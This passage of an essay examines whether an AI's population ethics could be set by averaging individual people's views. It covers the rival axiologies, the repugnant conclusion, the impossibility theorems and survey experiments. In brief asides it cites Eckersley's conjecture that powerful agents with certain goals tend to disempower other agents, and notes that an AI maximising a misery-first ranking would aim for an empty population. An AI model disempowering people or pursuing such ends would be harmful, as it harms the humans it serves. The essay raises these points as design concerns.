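# Population ethics for AI: can individual people's views be averaged?

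## Population ethics and the proposal to average people's views

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. Most moral comparisons involve the same people in every outcome. A tax or a vaccine, for example, leaves those people better or worse off, and the disagreement is about how much each gain and loss matters. Some choices also change who is born. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the field, mentions how many children to have, how much to invest in limiting climate change and how much to worry about human extinction. Judging such choices by their results requires a population axiology, which ranks populations from better to worse by how many lives each contains and how well those lives go. Philosophers have proposed many of these rankings but haven't agreed on one.

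The disagreement dates back at least to the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. The journal article *Sum of averages* recounts how he compared the goal of maximizing total well-being with that of maximizing average well-being. The two goals lead to the same choices when the number of people is constant, but often conflict when it varies, and in those cases Sidgwick favored the total. According to *Sum of averages*, few philosophers today accept his answer outright, and almost none favor the average.

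In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), mentioned in passing a way to handle the disagreement. One might take some kind of average of the rankings that individual people already hold, instead of working out which ranking is correct. The idea is a natural one, and it matters because a sufficiently powerful AI would have to act on some ranking.

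### Why a powerful AI cannot leave the question open

Suppose an AI system tries to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and has enough influence over medicine, housing or energy to affect how many people live in the coming centuries. Some of the outcomes it compares will contain more people than others, so the function ranks outcomes with different population sizes even if the designers never thought about population. Telling the system to maximise the sum of human well-being produces a very different ranking from telling it to raise well-being per person. Telling it to serve only the people alive today also produces a ranking, one that gives no weight to people born later.

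Telling the system to leave birth rates alone does not help much. Cheaper housing or longer lives will change how many children people have, even if no one intends it, and a system that ignores this effect assigns it zero value.

The more power a system has over the future, the more it needs an answer to population ethics. A chess program doesn't need one, and a system that only answers questions leaves the choice to its users. Armstrong made a similar point about his own list of alignment problems in a September 2019 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He said that if humanity reaches a well-aligned AI without a single trick and without keeping AI as a mere tool, somebody will have had to solve nearly all of those problems "directly or indirectly". He conceded that his claim depends heavily on the word "indirectly".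 That word matters even more for population ethics, where a system is most likely to acquire an answer by accident.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that even someone confident that humanity's survival is good still needs to know how good it is, because that may determine how much weight the risk of extinction deserves against other priorities. He draws on population ethics and decision theory to address this question. An AI that divides resources between present needs and the long-run future faces the same question.

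### Five ways to rank populations

A welfare level is a number for how well a whole life goes for the person living it. Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for that person, so a life at 0.3 is barely worth living. Nobody can measure such numbers in real lives, and the ones in the table are made up to show how the views differ. Everyone within a given population has the same level.

| Population | People (billions) | Welfare level | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view, c = 1 |
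|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 70 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 150 | 5 | 120 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.3 | −700 |

On the total view, a population is better the larger its sum of welfare. With N people at an average level of Q:

value = N × Q

This puts D first, then B, C and A. Adding a happy person counts as an improvement in the same way that making an existing person happier does. This does not mean people should have as many children as possible, since on a crowded planet another birth may reduce other people's total happiness by more than the new life adds. *Population Ethics* treats that as an open empirical question.

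On the average view, a population is better the higher its welfare per person:

value = Q

The order is now A, C, B, D, the exact reverse. Population size is no longer in the formula, and this has some ugly results. If a world contained one person in agony, adding a million people in very slightly milder agony would improve it by this formula, because the average would go up. Adding one billion people at −1, whose lives are bad for them, to population A would lower the average from 8 to about 7.2. Adding ten billion people at 5 instead, whose lives are good, would lower it to 6.5. So the average view implies that creating the miserable billion is better. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and it partly explains why the view has so few defenders.

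The critical-level view keeps the summing but raises the bar. Adding a person improves the outcome only if their welfare exceeds a fixed level c:

value = N × (Q − c)

With c at zero, this is the total view. With c at 1, as in the table, C ranks first and D last, since each of D's trillion people now counts as a loss of 0.7. The best population is D when c is between zero and about 0.11, B from there to about 0.71, C from there to 3.5, and A above 3.5. This sensitivity to c is worrying because no experiment could determine its correct value.

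A positive c also brings back the sadistic conclusion. At c = 1, adding a billion people at −1 lowers the value by 2, while adding ten billion people at 0.5 lowers it by 5, even though those ten billion have lives worth living. Some philosophers therefore replace the single level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the outcome neither better nor worse, nor leaves it exactly as good. *Population Ethics* finds this version less open to severe objections than the other views it covers earlier. However, it makes some pairs of populations incomparable, including A and a sufficiently large D. A utility function can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

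Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. Each additional person adds less value as the population grows, so the ranking resembles the total view's for small populations and the average view's for large ones. The formula is value = Q × f(N), where f rises with N but levels off towards a ceiling. As an illustration, take f(N) = N / (N + 20), with N in billions. Population A scores about 2.7, B 1.7, C 3.0 and D 0.3. The small worlds score well, and C scores slightly higher than A. For large populations, though, these views share the average view's problems with miserable lives, and the fixes that *Population Ethics* describes tend to create new problems.

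All four of these views depend only on how many people there are and how well they fare, whereas on a person-affecting view it also matters who those people are. Its central claim is that creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement, because nobody would have been worse off otherwise. *Population Ethics* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The standard version combines two principles: one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and a person's existence cannot be compared with that same person's never existing.

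Applying this view requires knowing who would exist in each population, which the table does not show. Suppose that the ten billion people in A would also exist in C, at 5 instead of 8. Then C is worse for all of them, and the twenty billion additional people do not count in its favour, even if they would be glad to be alive. If A and C have nobody in common, neither is better for anyone, and the view does not rank them.

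The slogan appeals to many people, but the principles behind it, taken strictly, also imply that creating someone whose life is unrelenting suffering does not make the outcome worse. Philosophers have tried many refinements, which continue to face objections. In the PhilPeople abstract for *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2026), Thornley notes that person-affecting views typically never require anyone to create extra people, all else equal. He then uses cases in which one person splits into two to build a dilemma for these views, one branch of which removes the advantages they seemed to have.

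### The repugnant conclusion

The total view ranks D above A, 300 to 80. In A, ten billion people have excellent lives. In D, a trillion people have lives barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that the total view leads to what he named the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) quotes his 1984 statement of it, which begins with a population of at least ten billion, the size of A.

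The objection is strong because it holds "for any" population A, however happy its people are. At 0.3 each, it takes about 267 billion people to match A's total. If the people of A were a hundred times happier, it would take about 27 trillion. Some number is always large enough, because the total view lets quantity make up for any loss of quality so long as lives stay above zero.

Rejecting the total view does not avoid the problem, as Parfit's mere addition argument shows. Suppose ten billion people at 6 are added to A, harming nobody. This does not seem to make things worse, since the newcomers are glad to be alive. Everyone is then levelled to 7.1. This looks like an improvement, because the total rises from 140 to 142, the average also rises, and the inequality disappears. But the new population is twice the size of A, and everyone in it is worse off than the people of A were. Repeating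 the two steps often enough produces a population like D. The argument never assumes that the total is what matters. To reject its conclusion, one must deny that adding good lives is harmless, that the levelled population is better, or that "better than" carries over from step to step.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion instead. *Population Ethics*, which is sympathetic to them, says their number is growing and gives several reasons to distrust the contrary intuition. People are bad at imagining very large numbers. They may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, when by definition it is a good one. They may also imagine belonging to each population, and they would rather be in A. These are fair points, though only the first depends on how large D is. The rival views also have implications that look at least as bad. Some such problem is unavoidable, since several impossibility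 theorems prove that no ranking can satisfy every condition that seems obviously right.

Asking people what they think and combining the answers is attractive because an AI developer who waits for philosophers to agree on population ethics may wait a long time.

### Where the averaging proposal comes from

Armstrong published version 0.9 of his research agenda on 17 June 2019. It aims to combine one person's many partial and conflicting preferences into a single utility function. Section 4.7 lists problems that would remain even if the agenda succeeded completely, including population ethics. Armstrong adds that his method might allow some sort of average of individual people's population ethics, but he gives no formula or procedure and does not specify exactly what would be averaged.

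A finished utility function has to give a number to every outcome, including A, B, C and D. Each person's function would therefore contain a complete population axiology, even if the person had never thought about the subject. Combining these functions looks like a natural extension of what Armstrong had already considered. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, a short post he wrote while preparing the agenda, he called it an "obvious" approach to weight each person's function by some measure of intensity, add the functions together and maximise the sum.

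In the same post, Armstrong raises a difficulty that affects population ethics. Many preferences concern how other people live, and simply adding preferences together may give a majority too much power over everyone else. He considers removing all preferences about other people before adding. But a view about whether A is better than D is almost entirely a preference about other people, so this would remove the views that the proposal is meant to average. His milder alternative removes only the wish that others should suffer, which would leave most views about population ethics in place.

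By September, Armstrong was treating the matter as unsettled. Asked in the Future of Life Institute interview how to get from one person's function to one for all of humanity, he discussed people who want others to come to harm and then said, "The other big question is population ethics." He went on to ask how to deal with new entities and with animals that may or may not be conscious, and who gets to count in the global utility function. Whose views to include is a separate question from how to rank A against D. Averaging people's views requires an answer to both, because an average can't be computed without knowing who is in it.

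One remark in the interview suggests why Armstrong might have expected an average to be good enough. He compared a person whose values are half total utilitarian and half average utilitarian with one whose values are split 45 to 55. A powerful AI would build very different futures for the two, but he argued that, from an ordinary human perspective, if the even split does not lead to disaster, the slightly uneven one should not either. If he is right, small errors in the weights should not be disastrous when the even split is safe, but this gives no reason to think that it is safe. Armstrong added that no such mixture would be acceptable alone, since it leaves out much else that people care about.

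### Two different averages

The word "average" now has two meanings. The average view is one of the rival rankings, and it ranks populations by the average welfare of their people. An average of views combines many people's population ethics into one ranking. If everyone on Earth held the total view, the average of their views would be the total view, which ranks D first, but the average view would still rank D last.

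Suppose Ann holds the total view, so her scores for A, B, C and D are 80, 200, 150 and 300. Ben holds a critical-level view with c at 2, so his scores are 60, 0, 90 and −1,700. Their average scores are 70, 100, 120 and −700, which exactly match the table's critical-level column, where c is 1. In this case, averaging produces a recognisable view halfway between Ann's and Ben's. It ranks C first, as Ben did, while Ann ranked C third.

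The result is this tidy because Ann and Ben use the same unit. Both add up welfare, and they differ only over where to start counting. Cara holds the average view, and her scores are 8, 2, 5 and 0.3. If Cara replaces Ben, the sums are 88, 202, 155 and 300.3, and Ann's order is unchanged only because totals are bigger numbers than averages. Multiplying all of Cara's scores by a thousand would not change her opinion, but the combined order would then match hers. Somebody therefore has to choose the scale before adding the scores. Armstrong already faced that choice when combining the preferences of a single person, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he had found several acceptable ways to make it but none that was intrinsically good.

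## The impossibility theorems and what they mean for an AI's goals

Ann, Ben and Cara each held a complete theory, so averaging their views only required a common scale. Most people instead have intuitions about particular cases. The impossibility theorems show that no theory fits several sets of popular intuitions, so a designer can't make averaging unnecessary by giving the AI one theory that fits all the common intuitions.

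### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's mere addition paradox compares three populations. In A, ten billion people have a welfare level of 8. A+ contains the same ten billion, still at 8, and another ninety billion at 1. B contains the same hundred billion people as A+, all at 2.

A+ seems no worse than A, because adding good lives seems harmless, and B seems better than A+, because levelling seems an improvement. Together, these judgements imply that B is better than A. Yet B seems worse than A, because nobody in it has an excellent life any more.

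Each view breaks the circle somewhere:

| View | A | A+ | B | Judgement it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | 170 | 200 | B is worse than A |
| Average | 8 | 1.7 | 2 | A+ is no worse than A |
| Critical-level, c = 1 | 70 | 70 | 100 | B is worse than A |
| Critical-level, c = 2 | 60 | −30 | 0 | A+ is no worse than A |
| Variable-value, f(N) = N / (N + 20) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | A+ is no worse than A |
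| Geometrism, r = 1.1 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 22.0 | B is better than A+ |

For values of c between 1 and about 1.33, the critical-level view contradicts two of the three judgements, which is worse than either of its rows suggests. It implies that A+ is worse than A and that B is better than A.

Greaves's *Population axiology* describes geometrism, the last row of the table, as a theory that the philosopher Theodore Sider built as a counterexample and did not seriously propose. It counts the best-off life in full, divides the next by a constant r, the next by r squared, and so on. (The table treats each billion people as one life.) Adding good lives always helps a little, and no number of drab lives can add up to much. But the theory is biased towards the well-off. If Jim's welfare is 100 and Bob's is 20, moving 40 units from Jim to Bob leaves both at 60, and with r at 1.1 the score falls from about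 118 to 115, even though almost nobody thinks that equality makes things worse in itself.

Person-affecting views work differently. One version counts only the people who exist in every available option. Between A and A+, only the original ten billion count, and they fare equally well in both, so the two tie. Between A+ and B, everyone counts, and B wins because ninety billion people gain 1 each while ten billion lose 6 each. Between A and B, only the original ten billion count, and B is worse for them. This version therefore agrees with all three judgements, but only when two options are available at a time. When all three are available, only the original ten billion count, and B comes last, although it beats A+ when only those two are available. Greaves calls this choice-set dependence and considers it arguably a deep problem. It is certainly a problem for a utility function, which gives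 B the same number whatever the other options are.

The version of the critical-level view that uses a range instead of a single level avoids the circular ranking in another way. If the range runs from 0 to 3, B is better than A+, but A is comparable with neither. A+ is then no worse than A without being at least as good as A, so it doesn't follow that B is better than A.

### Arrhenius's theorem

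One might suspect that the trouble lies in the mere addition step, which many people are willing to give up on reflection. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has therefore looked for weaker conditions that still conflict. He proved six impossibility theorems, and the one he reportedly regards as the strongest appears in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). It says that no population axiology satisfies all five of these conditions:

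- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: lifting enough people from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person, however badly off that person already is.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the level where that person ends up.
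- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many people that is.
- Weak Quality Addition: whoever else exists, there is some group of excellent lives, and some group of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

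As the abstract of *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* points out, earlier results all included a condition that rules out the repugnant conclusion, which some theorists accept. Weak Quality Addition instead rules out the *very* repugnant conclusion, on which the larger population also contains any number of people in torment. Fewer theorists are comfortable with that conclusion.

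A simplified derivation shows how the conflict arises. Let S be the group of bad lives that Weak Non-Sadism guarantees. We then apply Weak Quality Addition to a world that already contains S, and call the condition's excellent group H and its terrible group T.

1. Start with S, T and a vast crowd of people at 0.4.
2. By repeated use of Non-Elitism, this is at least as good as S, T, a number of excellent lives and a vast crowd at 0.3. Small gains to the crowd make up for the loss of the excellent lives.
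3. By repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority, that is at least as good as a population with everyone at 0.3. The excellent lives made up for the bad ones, so removing both is no improvement.
4. By Egalitarian Dominance, everyone at 0.3 is better than the same number at 0.2.
5. By Non-Elitism again, everyone at 0.2 is at least as good as H together with a crowd at 0.1.
6. By Weak Non-Sadism, H with that crowd is at least as good as H with S.

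So S, T and a crowd at 0.4 are better than S and H, but Weak Quality Addition implies the opposite. Egalitarian Dominance is necessary even though it looks obvious, because without it a ranking on which all populations are equally good would satisfy the other four conditions.

The familiar views violate different conditions. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition, since a large enough population outweighs any amount of torment. The average view and critical-level views with a positive c violate Weak Non-Sadism, and geometrism violates Non-Elitism. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, found an error in Arrhenius's published proof, but he thinks a slightly stronger but no more controversial premise repairs it. Objecting that welfare is hard to measure doesn't help much either. Arrhenius answers a proposal of that kind in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with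 Weak Ordering Assumptions* with a theorem that needs far less precise measurement.

### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Peter Eckersley (2019), a computer scientist then at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. Such a function puts every pair of outcomes in a definite order, so the theorems guarantee that it violates some strong ethical intuition. He applies this argument to existing software as well as future superintelligence. Software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades off lifespan, quality of life and fertility.

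Eckersley considers several ways around this and rejects them. Learning the function from human feedback does not help, because the theorems apply to any function learned this way, and the supervisors' own answers to pairwise questions will contain the same conflict. Mixing the competing goals with some exchange rate also fails, because the mixture is still a single function. Accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions would work mathematically, but he thinks it would be irresponsible while experts are so uncertain and there is no political consensus.

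He himself proposes two ways to build the uncertainty into the objective. One is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that if a set of conditions produces a cycle, at least two comparisons must be left open. In the trio, for example, if the system accepts that A+ is at least as good as A and that B is better than A+, it can't leave A and B unranked, because the first two rankings imply that B is better than A. The critical range from 0 to 3 leaves exactly two comparisons open, and a theory of this type, by the philosopher John Broome, is one that Eckersley says appears to meet the bounds he proved.

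His other method assigns probabilities to complete orderings, so a system might be 70 per cent confident that one outcome is better than another. He proves that, in a cycle of n comparisons, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. This is because every consistent ordering violates at least one comparison in the cycle, so the n probabilities add up to at least 1.

For A, A+ and B, the floor is one third. Giving equal probability to the total view, the average view and geometrism reaches this floor. Each view contradicts a different judgement, so each judgement is two-thirds likely to be true.

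But the floor drops quickly as cycles get longer, and Arrhenius's theorem requires applying Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority a great many times. With a thousand steps, every step can be 99.9 per cent likely. An AI that pauses only when it is seriously unsure would then never pause, even though the whole sequence leads to an outcome that almost everyone rejects.

### Whether uncertainty removes the conflict

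An AI with a partial ordering still needs a way to respond when it faces two unranked options. Eckersley lists six responses, though he admits that none is ideal: doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a better option, treating the options as equal, and doing further research.

Some rules for handling unranked options have a worse problem. Suppose the system may choose freely between unranked options, and it is revising a plan for the coming centuries. It can switch from B to A because it doesn't rank them against each other, and later from A to A+ for the same reason. Its ordering permits both steps, yet it ranks A+ as definitely worse than B. Preventing this requires a further rule, such as one that has the system remember which options it has already turned down. Treating unranked options as equal leads to a contradiction, because A would be exactly as good as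 both A+ and B, even though B is better than A+.

Assigning probabilities to the views leads to a similar difficulty. If the three views are equally likely, A+ is probably at least as good as A, B is probably better than A+, and A is probably better than B. A system that follows the more likely verdict in each comparison therefore ranks the options in a cycle, as majority voting can. Eckersley suggests a more careful rule, under which the system takes the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin and otherwise asks for supervision. Here all three options are equally likely to be best, so the system asks a supervisor, who may have the same intuitions that caused the problem.

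The system could instead multiply each view's scores by that view's probability and add the results. This again produces a utility function, which gives every population a single number, so the theorems apply to it.

So the conflict moves from the ranking to the rule for acting on it. We should expect this, because a decision rule for an AI specifies what the AI ought to choose, and Arrhenius also has versions of the theorems in which "ought to choose rather than" replaces "is better than". Greaves points to these versions in response to people who think the theorems trouble only consequentialists.

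The move could still be worth making. An AI that stops and asks before replacing A with B is safer than one that goes ahead, whichever population is better. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain goals will disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, but if true, they would give a reason to want uncertainty in an AI's goals even if population ethics were solved.

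### Must a theory avoid the repugnant conclusion?

According to Greaves, every impossibility theorem so far assumes that a theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion or a closely related conclusion. Anyone who accepts all of these conclusions can therefore keep the remaining conditions and adopt the total view.

Budolfson and Spears argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022) that a theory shouldn't be required to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because no plausible theory can. The average view seems to avoid it only because textbook cases start from an empty world. Suppose a trillion people already exist, all with welfare of exactly zero. Adding ten billion people at 8 raises the average to about 0.08. Adding a trillion people at 0.3 raises it to 0.15, so the average view also favours adding the trillion. Budolfson and Spears prove that total,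 average, critical-level and variable-value views all have implications of this kind for some starting population, and that the same holds for the very repugnant conclusion.

How much this result proves depends on what people find repugnant. Someone who objects to replacing a world of excellent lives with a world of drab ones may not object in the same way to adding drab lives to a world that is already dismal. That person can keep a condition about whole worlds and admit that the average view has other problems. Still, the result makes it hard to hold the repugnant conclusion against the total view alone. In a 2021 joint statement, Zuber and others also argue that a theory need not avoid the conclusion, though one can agree with that and still think the conclusion is false.

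Budolfson and Spears add that population ethics matters less for policy than people assume. Even if birth and death rates reached replacement levels overnight, the world would have about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion. On climate, the total and average views probably both recommend cutting emissions as fast as politics allows. But this argument depends on governments having few feasible options. A powerful AI might have many more options, and the two views disagree most about those that no government has.

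### Two other replies

Thomas questions the derivation's assumption that a finite number of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a drab one. He constructs a theory on which they can't. In this theory, welfare has two components, labelled love and money here just for illustration, and any amount of love outweighs any amount of money. Excellent lives contain love and drab lives contain none. Slight losses reduce only the money, so no series of them leads from an excellent life to a drab one. The theory satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions.

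This kind of theory has problems of its own. Budolfson and Spears object that it could let one more minute of opera for a single person outweigh lifelong severe intestinal pain for everyone else. Thomas himself gives a good argument for small steps, in which a century of intense pleasure is shortened by a millisecond at a time. He also thinks such views handle risk badly. If no number of drab lives can match a world of excellent ones, it is hard to explain why a one-in-a-trillion chance of the excellent world shouldn't outweigh the certainty of a vast number of drab but worthwhile lives. An AI that acts under uncertainty would constantly face choices like this.

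Thomas also suggests that, if small steps do exist, "better than" may be vague. He compares some of the theorems to sorites arguments, which start with a tall tree, assume that a millimetre never makes the difference, and conclude that every tree is tall. The usual explanation for the false conclusion is that "tall" is vague. Suppose we rank populations by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, with total welfare breaking ties. The repugnant conclusion no longer follows. Some slight loss must take a life from very good to not very good, and the principle that enough extra people make up for a slight loss fails at that step. But if "very good" has no sharp boundary, there is no particular step at which the principle definitely fails.

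Vagueness explains well why each step is so convincing. It is less useful to a designer, because a program that has to act will stop at some step, and vagueness gives no reason to choose that step over its neighbours. Thomas admits that the theories he uses to illustrate the idea are not very promising in themselves.

Knutsson (2024) denies that there is much of a problem to solve. He thinks largely correct answers appeared decades ago, in work such as the philosopher Clark Wolf's, which ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain. The strongest theorem assumes General Non-Extreme Priority, which lets gains to people who are already doing well make up for a loss to someone in misery. Knutsson finds this assumption extremely implausible, so the theorem doesn't trouble him. He also suspects a selection effect in which people who think the subject is unsolved are more likely to publish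 on it.

He is right that the theorems bind only people who accept their conditions, and that not everyone does. But his own position implies that the best population is an empty one. He accepts this, and treats what people may do about it as a separate question. An AI that simply maximised such a ranking would not ask that second question, and would aim for an empty population.

### What this does to an average of views

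The theorems matter for averaging because they apply to each person's views before those views are combined. Suppose Dan prefers A+ to A, B to A+, and A to B. A utility function would have to give A+ a higher number than A, B a higher number than A+, and A a higher number than B. No three numbers can do this, so Dan has no utility function to include in the average.

A program that learns from Dan's answers will score the populations anyway. If he describes each preference as a gap of one point, and the program finds the best-fitting scores by the usual method of least squares, all three populations will get the same score. Dan is then averaged in as indifferent, although he had a clear preference in every case. If the program happens to ask him twice about A+ and B, getting the same answer both times, and once about each of the other pairs, the best fit becomes 0.2 for B, 0 for A and −0.2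 for A+. The repeated question has put B above A and A above A+, the opposite of what he said about both pairs.

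## What surveys and experiments find about people's population ethics

Dan is invented, but experiments have found people much like him. For *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine online experiments on how Americans compare populations. They report 5,776 participants in total, although their recruitment figures add up to 4,776. After they removed people who failed checks or rejected a scenario's assumptions, 4,191 remained. Most of the experiments used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable).

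### How much happiness makes up for suffering

In one experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said that about 76 per cent of the people would have to be happy, or about three for each unhappy person, for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. Other participants said what share of each person's lifetime would have to be happy, and their average answer was 75 per cent.

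Participants may have given suffering extra moral weight, or they may just have thought torture more intense than falling in love. To separate the two explanations, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the feelings were mild and exactly equal in intensity, so that an hour of each would leave a person neutral overall. The average answer fell to about 61 per cent, which still gives suffering moderately more weight than happiness. But the most common answer was 51, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51, as someone who weighs the two equally would.

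Another experiment varied the intensity of the feelings. The table gives the average answers and the share that a person who simply added up units would require. The last column gives the weight on each unit of suffering that would make the average answer correct. The required shares and the weights are simple arithmetic and take "mild" to mean 1 on the scale, as the researchers described it.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Adding up units | Implied weight on suffering |
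|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% | 162 |

No single weight on suffering fits all the answers. The answers change by 20 points where the calculated values change by 98, so participants seem to give suffering almost no weight in the first row and an enormous weight in the last. They may have taken "mild" to mean something stronger than 1, but even if they took it to mean 10, the implied weights would run from about 0.5 to 16.

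Before these experiments, Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, had proposed measuring each person's exchange rate between good and bad directly. One of his sample questions is how many happy inhabitants a utopia would need, at minimum, to be worth creating if it also contained 100 people in extreme suffering. He expects the answer to depend on the wording, such as whether the question is about creating a world or preserving one. It may also depend on the kind of suffering. His example is Anna, who wants many years of flourishing in return for one minute of torture but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour.

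Althaus therefore suggests giving a few hundred people about thirty such dilemmas and ranking the people on each by how much weight they give suffering. If people have a general exchange rate, those who rank high on some dilemmas should rank high on the others. This would be a good test of whether there is anything stable to measure. But averaging people's views also requires knowing how much more weight one person gives suffering than another, which ranks don't show.

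Some people also answer that no number is large enough. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and 13 said no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. A single such answer makes the mean infinite, however many people disagree. A median avoids this but doesn't reflect how strongly people feel.

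Even finite answers can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose one person requires 50 per cent of a population to be happy and another requires 99. The average percentage is 74.5, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Averaging their ratios of happy to unhappy people, 1 to 1 and 99 to 1, instead gives 50 to 1.

The pilot also asked what people would *do*, while the 76 per cent answer was about which worlds are good. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that participants required more happiness to push a button that would create a population than to call that population good. A designer has to decide which answer to use, because a utility function ranks outcomes but an AI that maximises one also acts on the ranking.

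### Whether creating a happy person is neutral

Caviola and colleagues found that participants, on average, thought adding a happy person makes the world better. This conflicts with Narveson's slogan that we are neutral about making happy people, which is supposed to express common sense. They asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of one million neutral people. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, the average rating was 5.1 for adding a happy person (+100) and 3.1 for adding an unhappy person (−100). Adding a neutral person was rated slightly above 4.

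So the average participant thinks that creating a happy person is an improvement, and about as good as creating an equally unhappy person is bad. Some individuals disagree. In an earlier survey, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, Spears asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of respondents thought that both a happy life and a miserable life for the child would be morally relevant, while 15 per cent thought that only the misery would be.

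A second experiment, with 369 people, compared adding someone to an empty world and to a world of ten billion neutral people. Participants rated adding a happy person 5.6 in the empty world and 4.7 in the full one. On the total view, the newcomer adds the same amount to both worlds. On the average view, the newcomer brings the empty world's average to 100 and barely changes the full world's. The participants' ratings fell between these two views, as they would on a variable-value view.

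These answers seem inconsistent with the earlier ones. If people want three happy lives for each unhappy one, we might expect them to think that adding an unhappy person is worse than adding a happy person is good. The researchers suggest that people judge a change to a population differently from a whole population. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, a review for the research-evaluation service The Unjournal, also thinks these results seem contradictory.

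### Total or average welfare

Participants cared about both total and average happiness. When everyone was equally happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, which they would not do if only the average mattered to them. But this preference faded as the numbers grew, and they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million for a happy civilisation and 100 for an unhappy one. Under the total view, the ideal would be as many people as possible in the first case and none in the second.

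When the totals were equal, participants preferred the population with the higher average. For example, they favoured 4,000 people at 60 over 6,000 at 40, which both total 240,000. Caviola and colleagues then tested cases where one population had the higher total and the other had the higher average. They asked 213 people to compare 1,000 people at +100 with a larger but less happy population, telling some to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Another 248 people compared unhappy populations. In the table, 1 means the smaller population is definitely better, 4 means the two are equally good, and 7 means the larger one is definitely better.

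| Larger population | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The billion people in the last row have 500,000 times as much total happiness as the thousand, and each is halfway to the best bliss imaginable, but participants still leaned towards the thousand. This is a much stronger preference for quality than Parfit's objection requires, because the repugnant conclusion concerns lives barely above zero.

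A critical-level view can't explain the whole pattern. Participants were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 at 70, which would put the critical level, c, at about 69.7. Adding a neutral person would then be a serious loss, yet participants had rated it as slightly good. A variable-value view, where value = Q × f(N), fits better. The indifference in the second row means that f rises by about 43 per cent between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and the last row means that it doesn't double even by a billion. Participants' f would flatten out at the size of a town, whereas in the earlier illustration f was still rising at tens of billions.

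But this formula describes the average participant, and it may not fit any actual person. In the second row, the standard deviation was about 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 if people had picked from the seven options at random. The average there is close to "equally good", but participants disagreed sharply, and it's possible that few of them thought the populations were equally good.

The last experiment was close to the first step of the mere addition paradox. 237 people compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at +10, who lived too far away for inequality to cause trouble. The average rating was 2.7 for gut reactions and 3.4 for reflection, so participants thought that adding these good lives made things worse, whereas the paradox assumes that it seems harmless. Another 245 people compared two unhappy populations side by side, and they preferred 1,000 people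 at −100 plus 1,000 at −90 to the first 1,000 alone. Philosophers find this implication of the average view the hardest to accept.

People didn't endorse the average view as a principle. When Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it is bad to create unhappy people who are less unhappy than the existing average, participants said that it was. In the unhappy condition, 35 per cent followed the total view on the general question and the average view on the concrete cases, as did 27 per cent in the happy condition. Reflection moved people only slightly towards the total view. The shift was at most about three-quarters of a point in both of these experiments, and in the last one it was not statistically reliable for unhappy populations.

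### Fitting a formula to each person

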